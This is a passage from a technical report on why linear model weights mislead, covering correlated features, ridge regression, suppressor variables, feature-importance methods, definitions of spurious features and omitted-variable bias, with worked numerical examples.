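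Least squares splits the correlations with the outcome into one part for each combination and divides each part by its eigenvalue:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Shared part (0.55), divided by 1.9 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Opposing part (±0.05), divided by 0.1 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Weight | +0.79 | −0.21 |

The small gap between the two correlations grows tenfold and has opposite signs for the two features, so it outweighs everything they have in common. The general formula is

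$$w = \sum_k \frac{1}{v_k}\,(u_k \cdot R)\,u_k$$

where $R$ lists the correlations with the outcome, $u_k$ is the $k$-th combination and $v_k$ is its eigenvalue. The weights are unstable for the same reason. A difference that barely varies gives little evidence about its effect, so random errors in the data also grow when least squares divides by a small number.

The paper tests this account on two physics datasets. The first has 21,263 superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature, and the model predicts that temperature. The 81 features are the number of elements in the material plus ten statistics, such as the mean and the range, for each of eight properties of those elements. The second has 40,000 particles from simulated glass-forming liquids, and the model predicts how far each particle will move. The 60 features are six local properties,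 such as density, each averaged over ten distances. Both datasets contain many nearly identical features.

Sharma and colleagues first fitted each model to 500 resampled datasets with ten records per feature. Many features' weights varied between samples by at least their average size. With 200 records per feature, the weights varied much less and their averages hardly changed. Both models then had an R² of about 0.74 on training and test data, so they were not overfitting.

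Even so, similar features had weights of opposite sign. The mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses are strongly correlated, and both correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, but their weights have opposite signs. In the glass data, the signs of the weights flipped back and forth between neighbouring distances. Other researchers had attributed such flips to overfitting, but these results show that overfitting does not explain them in general. The paper shows mathematically that the flips are expected when each feature is correlated mainly with its neighbours, because the combinations of features with the smallest eigenvalues then alternate in sign most rapidly.

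The weighted mean of the atomic radii has one of the largest weights in the superconductor model. Its VIF is around 10,000, so the other 80 features predict it with an R² of about 0.9999. An analyst would need about 10,000 times as many records to estimate its weight as precisely as an uncorrelated feature's weight.

Sharma and colleagues interpret the weights of physically similar features only if those weights are similar. This test is sensible if each weight is supposed to describe one feature, but opposite signs can be meaningful. Atomic masses of 50 and 50 have a mean and a geometric mean of 50, while masses of 10 and 90 have the same mean but a geometric mean of 30. A positive weight on one of these means and a negative weight on the other could therefore measure how unequal the masses are, which a reader would miss by interpreting either weight alone.

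### What ridge regression repairs

Ridge regression adds the penalty strength $\alpha$ to every eigenvalue before dividing, so $1/v_k$ becomes $1/(v_k + \alpha)$. This form assumes the squared errors are averaged rather than summed. A penalty of 0.1 shrinks the part of the weights that comes from an eigenvalue of 1.9 by only 5%, but halves the part that comes from an eigenvalue of 0.1.

Ridge regression limits the instability because, with a penalty of $\alpha$, the variance inflation factor (VIF) can never exceed $1/(4\alpha)$. A penalty of 0.025 therefore keeps it at or below 10. Sharma and colleagues found the largest VIF close to this limit over a wide range of penalties, both in the physics data and in datasets on subjects such as wine quality and online news. With a penalty of 0.1 and ten records per feature, the physics models still predicted well, their weights varied much less between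 samples, and most of the sign changes disappeared.

The weights still depend on the penalty, as the two-feature example shows:

| Penalty $\alpha$ | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.789 | −0.211 | 0.368 |
| 0.05 | 0.615 | −0.051 | 0.363 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | +0.025 | 0.355 |
| 1 | 0.235 | +0.144 | 0.289 |

Between penalties of 0.05 and 0.1, the second weight changes sign while R² falls by less than 0.01. As the penalty grows, the weights approach a scaled-down copy of the correlations with the outcome. Their signs look more plausible partly because the weights carry less information about what happens when the other features stay fixed. Analysts usually choose the penalty that predicts best on new data, but Sharma and colleagues see no particular reason to expect that penalty to give the most meaningful weights, and no other basis for picking a single value. A penalty can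 also shift weight onto features that should not have it.

They suggest removing redundant features instead, for example those with a very large VIF. That makes the remaining weights more stable, but the credit then goes to whichever near-duplicate the analyst chose to keep.

### Equally good models with different weights

Correlated features also allow very different models to fit almost equally well. If the weights move a distance $\delta$ from their least-squares values along a combination with eigenvalue $v$, the mean squared error rises by $v\delta^2$. Sharma and colleagues call the combinations with small eigenvalues soft modes, after the movements of a physical system that take little energy.

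It follows that, among all models whose mean squared error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the weight of feature $j$ can lie anywhere in the range

$$w_j \pm \sqrt{\varepsilon \cdot \text{VIF}_j}$$

The atomic radius feature has a VIF of 10,000, so its standardised weight can move by 3.2 in either direction while R² falls by only 0.001.

A common way to measure a model's reliance on a feature is to shuffle that feature's values between records and see how much the error rises. Three models of the two-feature example give very different answers for the second feature:

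| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | R² | Rise in error when feature 2 is shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.79 | −0.21 | 0.368 | 0.09 |
| Feature 1 only | 0.60 | 0 | 0.360 | 0 |
| Larger weights | 1.00 | −0.44 | 0.358 | 0.35 |

For this reason, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) proposed studying a feature's importance across a class of models. Its measure, model class reliance, gives the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among models in the class that predict about equally well. If the lowest value is near zero, good prediction does not require the feature. In the example, the second feature is dispensable, although one of the three models depends on it heavily.

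### Features that only cancel noise

A feature can have a large weight even if it has no link to the outcome at all. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a model with two features. The first is the outcome plus some noise, and the second is the noise alone. Four equally common cases, with an outcome of +1 or −1 and noise of +2 or −2, are enough to show the effect:

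| Outcome | Noise | $x_1$ = outcome + noise | $x_2$ = noise | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| −1 | +2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

On its own, $x_2$ does not help predict the outcome, because each of its values occurs equally often with +1 and −1. Least squares has an R² of 0 on $x_2$ alone and 0.2 on $x_1$ alone. With both features, the weights are 1 on $x_1$ and −1 on $x_2$, the noise cancels, and R² is 1.

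Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor. Its weight is stable and correct, because no other set of weights predicts the outcome perfectly. Collecting more data or choosing a sparser model would not necessarily remove $x_2$, because any linear model without it predicts much worse.

Wilming and colleagues give a case in which the suppressor's weight is more than twice the informative feature's. Raw weights depend partly on the features' units. If both features are standardised, the suppressor's weight in their two-feature model is always smaller than the informative feature's, though it can come close. In the four cases above, it is 89% as large.

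Medicine offers a more familiar example. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age before it can tell whether someone's pressure is unusually high. Suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and the risk of disease depends only on the excess above normal. The ideal risk score is then

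$$\text{score} = \text{blood pressure} - 0.5 \cdot \text{age} - 100$$

Age has a negative weight even though people of all ages are equally likely to have the disease. If the average patient is 50 years old and has a blood pressure of 125, a 70-year-old with a blood pressure of 140 has a score of 5, made up of +15 for blood pressure and −10 for age. A reader could easily conclude from the −10 that old age protects against the disease.

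### The activation pattern

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2014, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Weights describe how to extract the outcome from the features. The authors wanted to know the reverse, which is how each feature changes as the model's output changes. With every variable measured from its average, they wrote each feature as a multiple of the output plus a remainder:

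$$x_j = a_j\hat{y} + e_j$$

If the remainder $e_j$ is uncorrelated with the output, then $a_j$ must equal $\text{Cov}(x_j, \hat{y})/\text{Var}(\hat{y})$. The variance of the output is the same for every feature, so it does not affect comparisons between them and can be left out. This gives the activation pattern, the covariance of each feature with the model's output:

$$a_j = \text{Cov}(x_j, \hat{y}) = \sum_k \text{Cov}(x_j, x_k)\,w_k$$

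In the four cases, $x_1$ has a variance of 5, $x_2$ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is also 4. With weights of 1 and −1, the activation pattern is

$$a_1 = 5 - 4 = 1, \qquad a_2 = 4 - 4 = 0$$

so the suppressor gets exactly zero.

Wilming and colleagues derive the same result for a more general model, in which both features contain normally distributed noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. The best weights are proportional to 1 and $-cs_1/s_2$. Multiplying them by the full covariance of the features gives

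$$a_1 \propto 1 + s_1^2(1-c^2), \qquad a_2 = 0$$

The paper prints $s_1^2(1-c^2)$ for the first feature, omitting the term 1, which is the variance of the outcome. The printed formula therefore appears to use only the covariance of the noise. It cannot be right, because it would give $x_1$ a value of zero when the noise cancels completely, even though $x_1$ is the only feature with any information about the outcome. The result for the suppressor is zero with or without the missing term.

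In a least-squares fit, each feature's covariance with the prediction equals its covariance with the outcome, as derived at the start of this section. The activation pattern therefore only lists the features' covariances with the outcome, which an analyst could calculate without fitting a model. For the four flats, the pattern is positive for the number of rooms and does not show that the model lowers the price for each extra room.

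A feature that the model ignores can also have a large activation pattern. For example, if the flat model used only area, the number of rooms would still correlate with its predictions. The pattern is a good summary of which features correlate with the outcome, but it does not show how the model calculates its predictions.

### Which methods give the suppressor credit

Wilming and colleagues worked out what a range of explanation methods do with the suppressor. Applied to the four cases above, the main methods give these results:

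| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, or gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value, features filled in independently | 2 | 2 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 10 | 8 |
| Rise in squared error after setting its weight to zero | 5 | 4 |
| Smallest change that brings the first case to the decision boundary | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Spread of the average prediction given the feature (FIRM) | 1 | 0 |
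| Weight times covariance with the outcome | 1 | 0 |

The suppressor ties with the only informative feature in mean absolute Shapley value. LIME approximately recovers the weights of a linear model, so it also assigns importance to the suppressor. Partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction at each value of a feature, slope downwards for $x_2$. Shapley values that account for the correlations between features are zero for $x_2$ in these four cases, because each value of $x_1$ occurs only once and already determines the prediction. They are nonzero in the paper's more general model, which has correlated and normally distributed noise, because learning $x_2$ still changes the expected prediction once $x_1$ is known.

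The paper also finds that integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the case, credits the suppressor. The paper's printed formula contains squared feature values, but for a linear model the method gives the weight times the distance from the baseline, which is the centred contribution. The suppressor therefore still receives credit whenever its value differs from its baseline.

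The methods that give $x_2$ zero all use the relationship in the data between each feature and the output or the outcome. Shapley values may or may not give $x_2$ zero, depending on how R² is calculated for each set of features. If they divide up R² using only the weights of the full model, as in the last row of the table, $x_2$ gets zero. If the analyst fits a new model to each set of features, R² rises from 0.2 to 1 when $x_2$ is added to $x_1$, and $x_2$ gets 0.4 of the total.

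An earlier experiment found the same division in a larger problem. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 64 pixels. An image's class affected only pixels on the left side. A strong disturbance unrelated to the class affected both upper corners, so a model could use the upper right corner to remove the disturbance from the upper left. Random noise covered the whole image.

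The researchers trained logistic regressions and scored each explanation by how often it ranked a pixel with information about the class higher than a pixel without any. Guessing would score 0.5. At the strongest signal, the models were almost perfectly accurate. The activation pattern and FIRM scored close to 1, while LIME and the shuffling methods stayed at around 0.6. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right corner, which had no information about the class, than to the lower left, which had only the class signal and background noise.

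This shows that an accurate linear model can give weight to parts of an image where the classes do not differ. It does not show that LIME and shuffling failed to describe the models, because the benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class, so methods that measure this association do best on it.

### Should an unrelated feature count as important?

Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is associated with the outcome, a requirement they call the statistical association property. In their view, people use explanations to check models, make discoveries and decide what to change in the world, and all three uses go wrong if an unrelated feature can appear important. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to a disease may reject a correct model because age ranks highly in its explanation, and a researcher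 who does not know this may publish a false discovery.

Others hold that an explanation should report what the model does. The integrated gradients paper formally requires that if two inputs differ in only one feature and the model gives them different predictions, that feature must get some credit. Chen and colleagues, whose loan and mortality models appeared earlier, accepted both aims and argued that the choice between them should depend on the application.

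No method can satisfy both requirements for a suppressor such as $x_2$. With $x_1$ fixed at 3, changing $x_2$ from 2 to −2 changes the prediction from 1 to 5, so the sensitivity axiom of integrated gradients would require giving $x_2$ credit. But $x_2$ is unrelated to the outcome, so Haufe and colleagues would forbid that credit. A better algorithm could not settle the disagreement, because it is about what importance means.

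Part of the disagreement arises because a feature can change alone or along with other features. If a clerk changes a patient's age on file from 50 to 70 but leaves the blood pressure the same, the risk score falls by 10. If the patient grows 20 years older, normal ageing also raises their blood pressure by 10, and the score stays the same. Haufe and colleagues use a similar case to question whether the model is "using" a suppressor feature like age, since its output is unrelated to that feature across the population. But a clerk could still enter the wrong age, and the patient would then get the wrong score.

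The case also shows the risk of removing a feature because its activation pattern is zero, as it is for age. Suppose ages have a standard deviation of 20 and the excess pressure a standard deviation of 10. Without age, the best linear prediction of the excess from blood pressure has an R² of 0.5 instead of 1. It gives a 70-year-old whose pressure is normal for their age a score of +5, and a 30-year-old whose pressure is normal for their age a score of −5. Removing age would make the model less accurate and bias it against older people.

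The statistical association property therefore suits a researcher looking for features related to a disease, but not an engineer deciding which inputs to keep. Haufe and colleagues mention developers who want to find and remove unused features, and for that purpose a suppressor has to count as used. Their warning about careless reading still holds, because a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex in a hiring model could mean that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from another feature, and the weight alone doesn't show which.

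Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that a suppressor in real data will often have some association with the outcome, and that it is then unclear how much importance it should get.

### Separate questions about one feature

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, avoid a single definition by asking what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. They distinguish several answers, which can be applied both to age in the blood pressure model and to a redundant feature, such as temperature in Fahrenheit in a bike rental model that already includes it in Celsius:

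| Type of relevance | Question | Age | Fahrenheit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Does the prediction change if only this input changes? | Yes | Yes, unless its weight is zero |
| Marginal | Is the feature associated with the outcome by itself? | No | Yes, if temperature is |
| Conditional | Does it add information once the other features are known? | Yes | No |
| Risk-based | Does the lowest achievable error rise without it? | Yes | No |
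| Causal | Would changing it in the world change the outcome? | No | No |

People who want explanations to describe the model are asking the functional question, while Haufe's group is asking the marginal one. A nonzero weight in a linear model settles only the functional question. Age and the Fahrenheit copy can both have large weights, although age adds essential information and the copy adds none.

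Raskutti and colleagues give an example meant to show that a feature can be irrelevant to the outcome on its own but relevant given another feature. The example does not work as printed, because the outcome equals the first feature exactly, so the second adds nothing. The suppressor is a valid example of the same point.

They also apply the framework to fairness. Demographic parity requires predictions to be unrelated to a protected attribute across the population, and the blood pressure score meets this standard for age. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar predictions, which they interpret to mean that changing only the attribute should not change the prediction. The score fails this test because two patients with the same blood pressure and different ages get different scores. An auditor could therefore correctly report either that the model depends on age or that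 its scores are independent of age.

Raskutti and colleagues compared common feature importance methods on simulated data with known structure. When the outcome depended on pairs of nearly identical features, shuffling and integrated gradients gave both features in each pair high importance. Removing one feature at a time and refitting the model gave both low importance, because either could replace the other. Someone who used these low scores to choose which features to delete might remove both features in a pair and lose their information entirely.

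The answers to the first four questions don't settle the causal one. Blood pressure passes all four, but if the disease raises blood pressure rather than the other way round, a drug that lowers the pressure will improve the patient's score without treating the disease.

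## What makes a feature spurious

A model should not rely on some features even though their weights are stable, precise and useful for prediction. Writers call these features spurious, but they use the word for several different faults. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) argues that the term has no coherent meaning in standard statistics, because training uses any feature that helps predict the outcome.

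### Four meanings of the word

The simplest cause of a spurious feature is chance. If an analyst tests 1,000 irrelevant words for correlation with the sentiment of some reviews, about 50 will be significant at the usual 5% level. These correlations disappear in new reviews from the same source, so an ordinary test set exposes them.

A feature can be spurious because of how the data was collected. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers often paid people to write the second sentence, and many writers produced a contradiction by adding a negation. Words such as "not" therefore predict contradiction in these datasets, but according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), they do not predict it in text written under more natural conditions.

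A simple model from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, shows why more data doesn't help. Suppose a word is equally common in positive and negative examples, but the people collecting the data throw away a share $r$ of the negative examples that contain it. Among the remaining examples with the word, the positive share is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

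If $r$ is 0.5, the positive share is about 67%, however many examples they collect.

Kaushik and colleagues prefer a causal definition. They call a link between a feature and an outcome spurious if it comes from confounding, where something else influences both, rather than from any direct or indirect effect of the feature. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, traces this causal usage to a 1954 paper by Simon, but describes the everyday idea of a spurious feature as one that is useful in the training data and unreliable in general.

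In the rest of this report, a feature is spurious if its link to the outcome in the training data fails in data from another setting. This definition suits the claim about poorly fitting models because it concerns the harm such a feature does, and an analyst can check it by collecting data in the other setting. A causal definition would require knowing what causes the outcome, and it would label non-causal features spurious even if they predict well everywhere. But under the definition used here, a feature can be spurious for one use and sound for another, so the label is incomplete without a named setting.

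The meanings of "spurious" overlap. Chance correlations also fail to hold in other settings, and Eisenstein argues that non-causal links are inherently less likely to last. A change of setting usually alters how often things occur together but leaves most causal mechanisms intact.

### Suppressors, proxies and surprising weights

Age was a suppressor in the blood pressure model. It had no link of its own to the disease, so no such link could fail in a new setting. But the model does depend on normal blood pressure rising with age at the same rate there.

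A feature can be a reliable proxy without being a cause. In a model that predicts flat prices without using floor area, the number of rooms gets a weight of +70 because flats with more rooms are usually larger. This is true in most towns, so the feature is reliable there. It would become spurious in a town where landlords had divided large rooms into several small ones, because more rooms would no longer indicate a larger flat.

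Whether a weight is unintuitive depends on what people expect, so an unintuitive weight isn't necessarily spurious. The weight of −30 per room in the model that included area is surprising but may hold everywhere. The snow behind the wolves was spurious even though it was easy to understand.

### Three hard cases

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that a smaller share of them died than of other pneumonia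 patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Invented numbers show how much the weight depends on the treatment. Suppose pneumonia kills 11% of other patients, 5% of asthmatic patients in intensive care and 20% of asthmatic patients at home. With asthma as the only feature, its weight in a logistic regression is

$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} - \ln\frac{0.11}{0.89} = -0.85$$

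if all asthmatic patients receive intensive care, and +0.70 if they all stay at home.

The negative weight on asthma predicts well for new patients at the same hospitals. It is also causal in a sense, since asthma leads to intensive care, which prevents deaths. The definition that Kaushik and colleagues use would not count asthma as spurious, because asthma affects deaths indirectly. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, it would withdraw the intensive care that had made the prediction accurate. Asthma is therefore spurious for deciding whom to send home, though not for forecasting deaths under the old admission policy.

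The project's neural networks were more accurate, but the researchers considered them too risky for patients. They knew how to correct the asthma problem in a network but could not tell what other dangerous patterns it might contain. They used logistic regression instead, where they could see the asthma weight and change it to zero or a positive number. Deleting the feature and refitting the model might not have worked as well, since part of the negative weight could have shifted to related features such as wheezing.

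The second case comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME. Its classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity and was right for 94.0% of held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier used words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. If the two groups were equally large, guessing atheism whenever "Posting" appeared and Christianity otherwise would be right 72% of the time.

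Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on these pages, where guessing would give 50%. After they removed many of the words that do not generalise and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on held-out posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who relied on the held-out posts would have chosen the worse classifier. The experiment does not isolate the effect of "Posting", because the researchers removed many words at once.

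The name "Spielberg" is harder to classify. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) fitted a logistic regression to sentences from film reviews, with one feature per word. "Spielberg" had a large positive weight, and "Seagal", the name of an action-film actor, had a more negative weight than "failure".

Replacing the director's name does not normally change whether a sentence is favourable, so the name itself does not cause the label. But a good director helps to make good films, which lead to good reviews. So whether the link is causal depends on whether the question is about the wording of a review or about the film. Wang and Culotta point out that a bad film by Spielberg could mislead the classifier. Until he makes one, the link may hold in reviews from many sources.

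| Feature and prediction | Predictive on new data from the same source? | Causal? | Stable elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, lower risk of death | Yes | Yes, through the treatment | Not if the model decides who is treated |
| "Posting", atheism | Yes | No | No |
| "Spielberg", good review | Probably | The name is not, but the director may be | Only while critics like his films |

### Estimating the effect of a word

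Collecting data in another setting is the most direct test, but an analyst may not have access to one. Wang and Culotta looked for evidence in the original data instead. They call a word genuine if, all else being equal, people would expect it to help determine a sentence's label. For each sentence $s$ that contains the word $w$, their method finds the sentence $s^*$ without it whose surrounding words are most similar. The estimated treatment effect is the average difference between the labels, which are +1 or −1:

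$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \text{ contains } w} (y_s - y_{s^*})$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentences containing the word. In one match, a positive sentence that calls a film "refreshing" pairs with a negative one that uses "rare" in the same place, so the difference is 2. In another, a positive sentence about the direction of "Spielberg" pairs with a positive one about the direction of "Kevin", so the difference is 0.

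Many sentences have no close match, so the estimated effect is often unreliable. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second logistic regression to recognise spurious words from the estimated effect, the closeness of the matches, the word's original weight and several other measures. Human annotators labelled the words as spurious or genuine. Given one word of each kind, the second model ranked them correctly 66% to 82% of the time across four datasets of reviews, online comments and tweets. This is better than chance, but not reliable enough to determine whether a single word is spurious.

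They then removed the suspected words from the original classifier. On sentences where a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, such as negative sentences about Spielberg, the same ranking measure rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for book reviews. It fell by about 20 points on sentences where the spurious words had helped. Some of this trade-off arises because the researchers used the spurious words to choose both groups of sentences.

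### Reviews with minimal edits

Kaushik and colleagues had people write the missing comparisons. They took 2,440 film reviews and paid workers to reverse the sentiment of each one without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the word frequencies in different sets of reviews:

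| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original reviews | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| 1,700 revised reviews | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| 3,400 reviews, half of each | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| 3,400 original reviews | 85.1% | 54.3% |

The classifiers trained on only one kind of review gave large weights to seemingly irrelevant words, such as "romantic", which correlated with positive sentiment, and "horror", which correlated with negative sentiment. These words were no longer predictive in classifiers trained on both kinds together.

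Simple counts explain the change. Suppose "horror" appears in 70 negative and 30 positive original reviews, and the workers keep it when they reverse the sentiment. It then appears in 70 positive and 30 negative revised reviews, so the combined data have 100 of each with the word. In the revised reviews alone, "horror" is associated with positive sentiment, which also helps explain why a classifier trained on the original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones.

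Kaushik and colleagues say that the workers never edited these irrelevant words, but this cannot be true of "even", which is on their list and is also one of the words that workers most often deleted from negative reviews.

The correlations cancel only if the original reviews stay in the training data. In another set of edited film reviews, where every edit reversed the label, Gardner and colleagues found about as many suspicious correlations in the edited texts as in the originals.

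The classifier trained on the combined data was also more accurate on other datasets than one trained on the same number of original reviews. Accuracy rose from 81.8% to 87.6% on Yelp reviews, from 74.7% to 77.1% on Amazon reviews and from 61.2% to 66.5% on tweets. This suggests that some of the lost weights belonged to features that were spurious in the sense used here. The edits also gave the classifier more examples of words that do express sentiment, so removing spurious correlations may not account for the whole gain.

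### Is every word spurious?

Gardner and colleagues argue that, when the task is to understand language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Their example is "amazing", which is more common in positive film reviews. A competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence.

Consider four equally common phrases:

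| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| good | Positive |
| bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so a linear model with one feature per word has an R² of 0. If only one phrase in ten contained "not", phrases with "good" would be positive 90% of the time and the model would give "good" a positive weight. That weight would depend on how rare negation happened to be in the data. Gardner and colleagues accept that using such correlations is sensible if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, but they object to treating that accuracy as evidence that a machine understands language.

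They also propose a statistical test for words whose labels are unevenly distributed. With two labels and a correction for testing 28,000 words, a word that occurs 100 times must have the same label in about 75% of cases to count as an artefact. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 52.5% is enough. In a dataset for natural language inference, even "for" and "to" count as artefacts. With a large enough dataset, the test would flag almost every word, so it cannot identify the words whose association with a label will not hold in other data.

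Eisenstein replied that these correlations are not all equally suspect. In a sentence that calls a pizza amazing, both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive sentiment, but a reviewer who dislikes pizza is much easier to imagine than one who uses "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while many replacements for "amazing" would reverse it. The edited reviews support this distinction, since "amazing" is among the words workers most often added to make a negative review positive.

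Eisenstein formalizes this with a toy grammar in which people review pizza and sushi equally often. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is $(1+\alpha)/2$, where $\alpha$ measures how strongly the reviewers favour pizza. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 in the training data and −0.6 elsewhere, the share falls from 80% to 20% without any word changing its meaning. Removing every correlation would require both setting $\alpha$ to zero and having negation appear in exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones, which almost never happens in real language.

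A word can also affect sentiment without correlating with it. None of the words in the four phrases correlates with sentiment, yet adding or removing "not" always reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that correlation with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious link, and that identifying such a link requires knowledge of the subject.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates two kinds of words that researchers have called spurious. A film title such as "Titanic" is irrelevant, because replacing it rarely changes the sentiment of a review. The word "not" is necessary but insufficient, because removing it often changes the correct answer but its presence does not determine it. Forcing a model to ignore an irrelevant word does little harm, but doing the same with "not" made the paper's models much worse.

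The word "not" can therefore have both a sound link and a spurious link to contradiction. It reverses the meaning of a phrase in any setting, and it also predicts contradiction because of how paid writers produced their sentences. A linear model with one feature per word combines both links in a single weight.

Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for predicting well in a known range of settings, because it separates "pizza" from "amazing". Gardner and colleagues' stricter standard suits tests of language understanding, but nearly every weight in a linear text classifier would count as spurious under it.

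### What the weights can reveal

The weights alone can never show that a feature is spurious, because they are learned only from the training data and spuriousness depends on what happens in another setting. Suppose "Spielberg" and "enjoyable" had the same correlations with the label and with every other word. Least squares would give them equal weights and equal standard errors. If Spielberg then made a series of bad films, the link between "Spielberg" and the label would fail while the one for "enjoyable" held, but the original weights could not have shown which link would fail.

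Other checks on the model have the same limitation. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* describes invariance tests, in which an analyst changes something that should not matter and sees whether the prediction changes. In a linear model that counts words, replacing "Spielberg" with "Kevin" changes the weighted sum by the difference between their weights. The weights already show this difference, so the test adds only the analyst's belief that the name should not matter.

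Comparing a feature's weights in two settings can provide evidence that the feature is spurious. In the invented pneumonia example, the asthma weight changed from −0.85 to +0.70 when the treatment changed. The comparison requires data from the second setting, and a weight can also change because the features are correlated differently there.

In practice, readers find spurious features by comparing the weights with what they already know. Researchers caught the asthma rule because they knew that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients. But readers can only question the patterns they see. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rules from the 1990s did not mention chest pain or heart disease, and researchers noticed the same problem with those features only when a newer, more readable model showed them.

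## How a poor fit puts weight on spurious features

A linear model can fit poorly because it lacks something that would help predict the outcome. If another feature is correlated with the missing part, least squares gives that feature weight as a proxy because doing so lowers the training error. The proxy is spurious if the correlation does not hold in another setting.

A linear model can put weight on spurious features when it omits a relevant feature, misses a curved relationship, relies on a noisy measurement, or has a penalty that keeps its weights small. Omitted features and noisy measurements leave out information, so no model using the same features could fully repair the fit. Only missed curves and penalties count as underfitting, because they make the model too rigid.

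### An omitted feature

Removing area from the model of four flats changed the weight of rooms from −30 to +70. It also lowers R² from 1 to 0.84. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) extends the formula behind that change to models with any number of remaining features. Statisticians call it Cochran's formula and economists call it omitted-variable bias:

$$\tilde{w}_j = w_j + w_u d_j$$

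Omitting a feature $u$ from a linear model changes the weight of each remaining feature $j$ from $w_j$ to $\tilde{w}_j = w_j + w_u d_j$. The weights $w_j$ and $w_u$ come from the full model, and $d_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a regression that predicts $u$ from the remaining features. The added term $w_u d_j$ comes from the part of $u$ that the remaining features predict, and the rest of $u$ becomes part of the error.

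Suppose the full price formula also holds in a town where landlords divide large rooms. A flat of 60 m² with two rooms sells for 340, and the model without area predicts 327.5. If the landlord splits one of the rooms, the price falls to 310 but the prediction rises to 397.5, so the error grows from 12.5 to 87.5.

The asthma weight has the same origin, because the pneumonia model omitted the treatment. In the invented pneumonia figures, asthma adds 9 percentage points to the risk of death (from 11% to 20%), and intensive care takes off 15 (from 20% to 5%). If only asthmatic patients receive intensive care, and a share $q$ of them do, a linear model of the risk with asthma as its only feature gives it a weight of

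$$9 - 15q$$

The weight on asthma is −6 if all asthmatic patients receive intensive care, 0 if 60% do, and +9 if none do. At a hospital with the 60% policy, asthma would appear not to matter in the model.

The textbook also includes a version of the formula, which it credits to Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), that connects the misplaced weight to the size of the error:

$$(\tilde{w}_j - w_j)^2 = A \cdot \frac{B}{1-B} \cdot \frac{E}{V}$$

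$E$ is the sum of squared errors of the model without $u$, and $A$ is the share of that error that adding $u$ would remove. $V$ is the variation in feature $j$ that the other features in the model do not explain, and $B$ is the share of $V$ that $u$ explains. For the flats, $A$ is 1, $B$ is 0.914, $E$ is 1,875 and $V$ is 2. The product is 10,000, and its square root is 100, the distance from −30 to +70.

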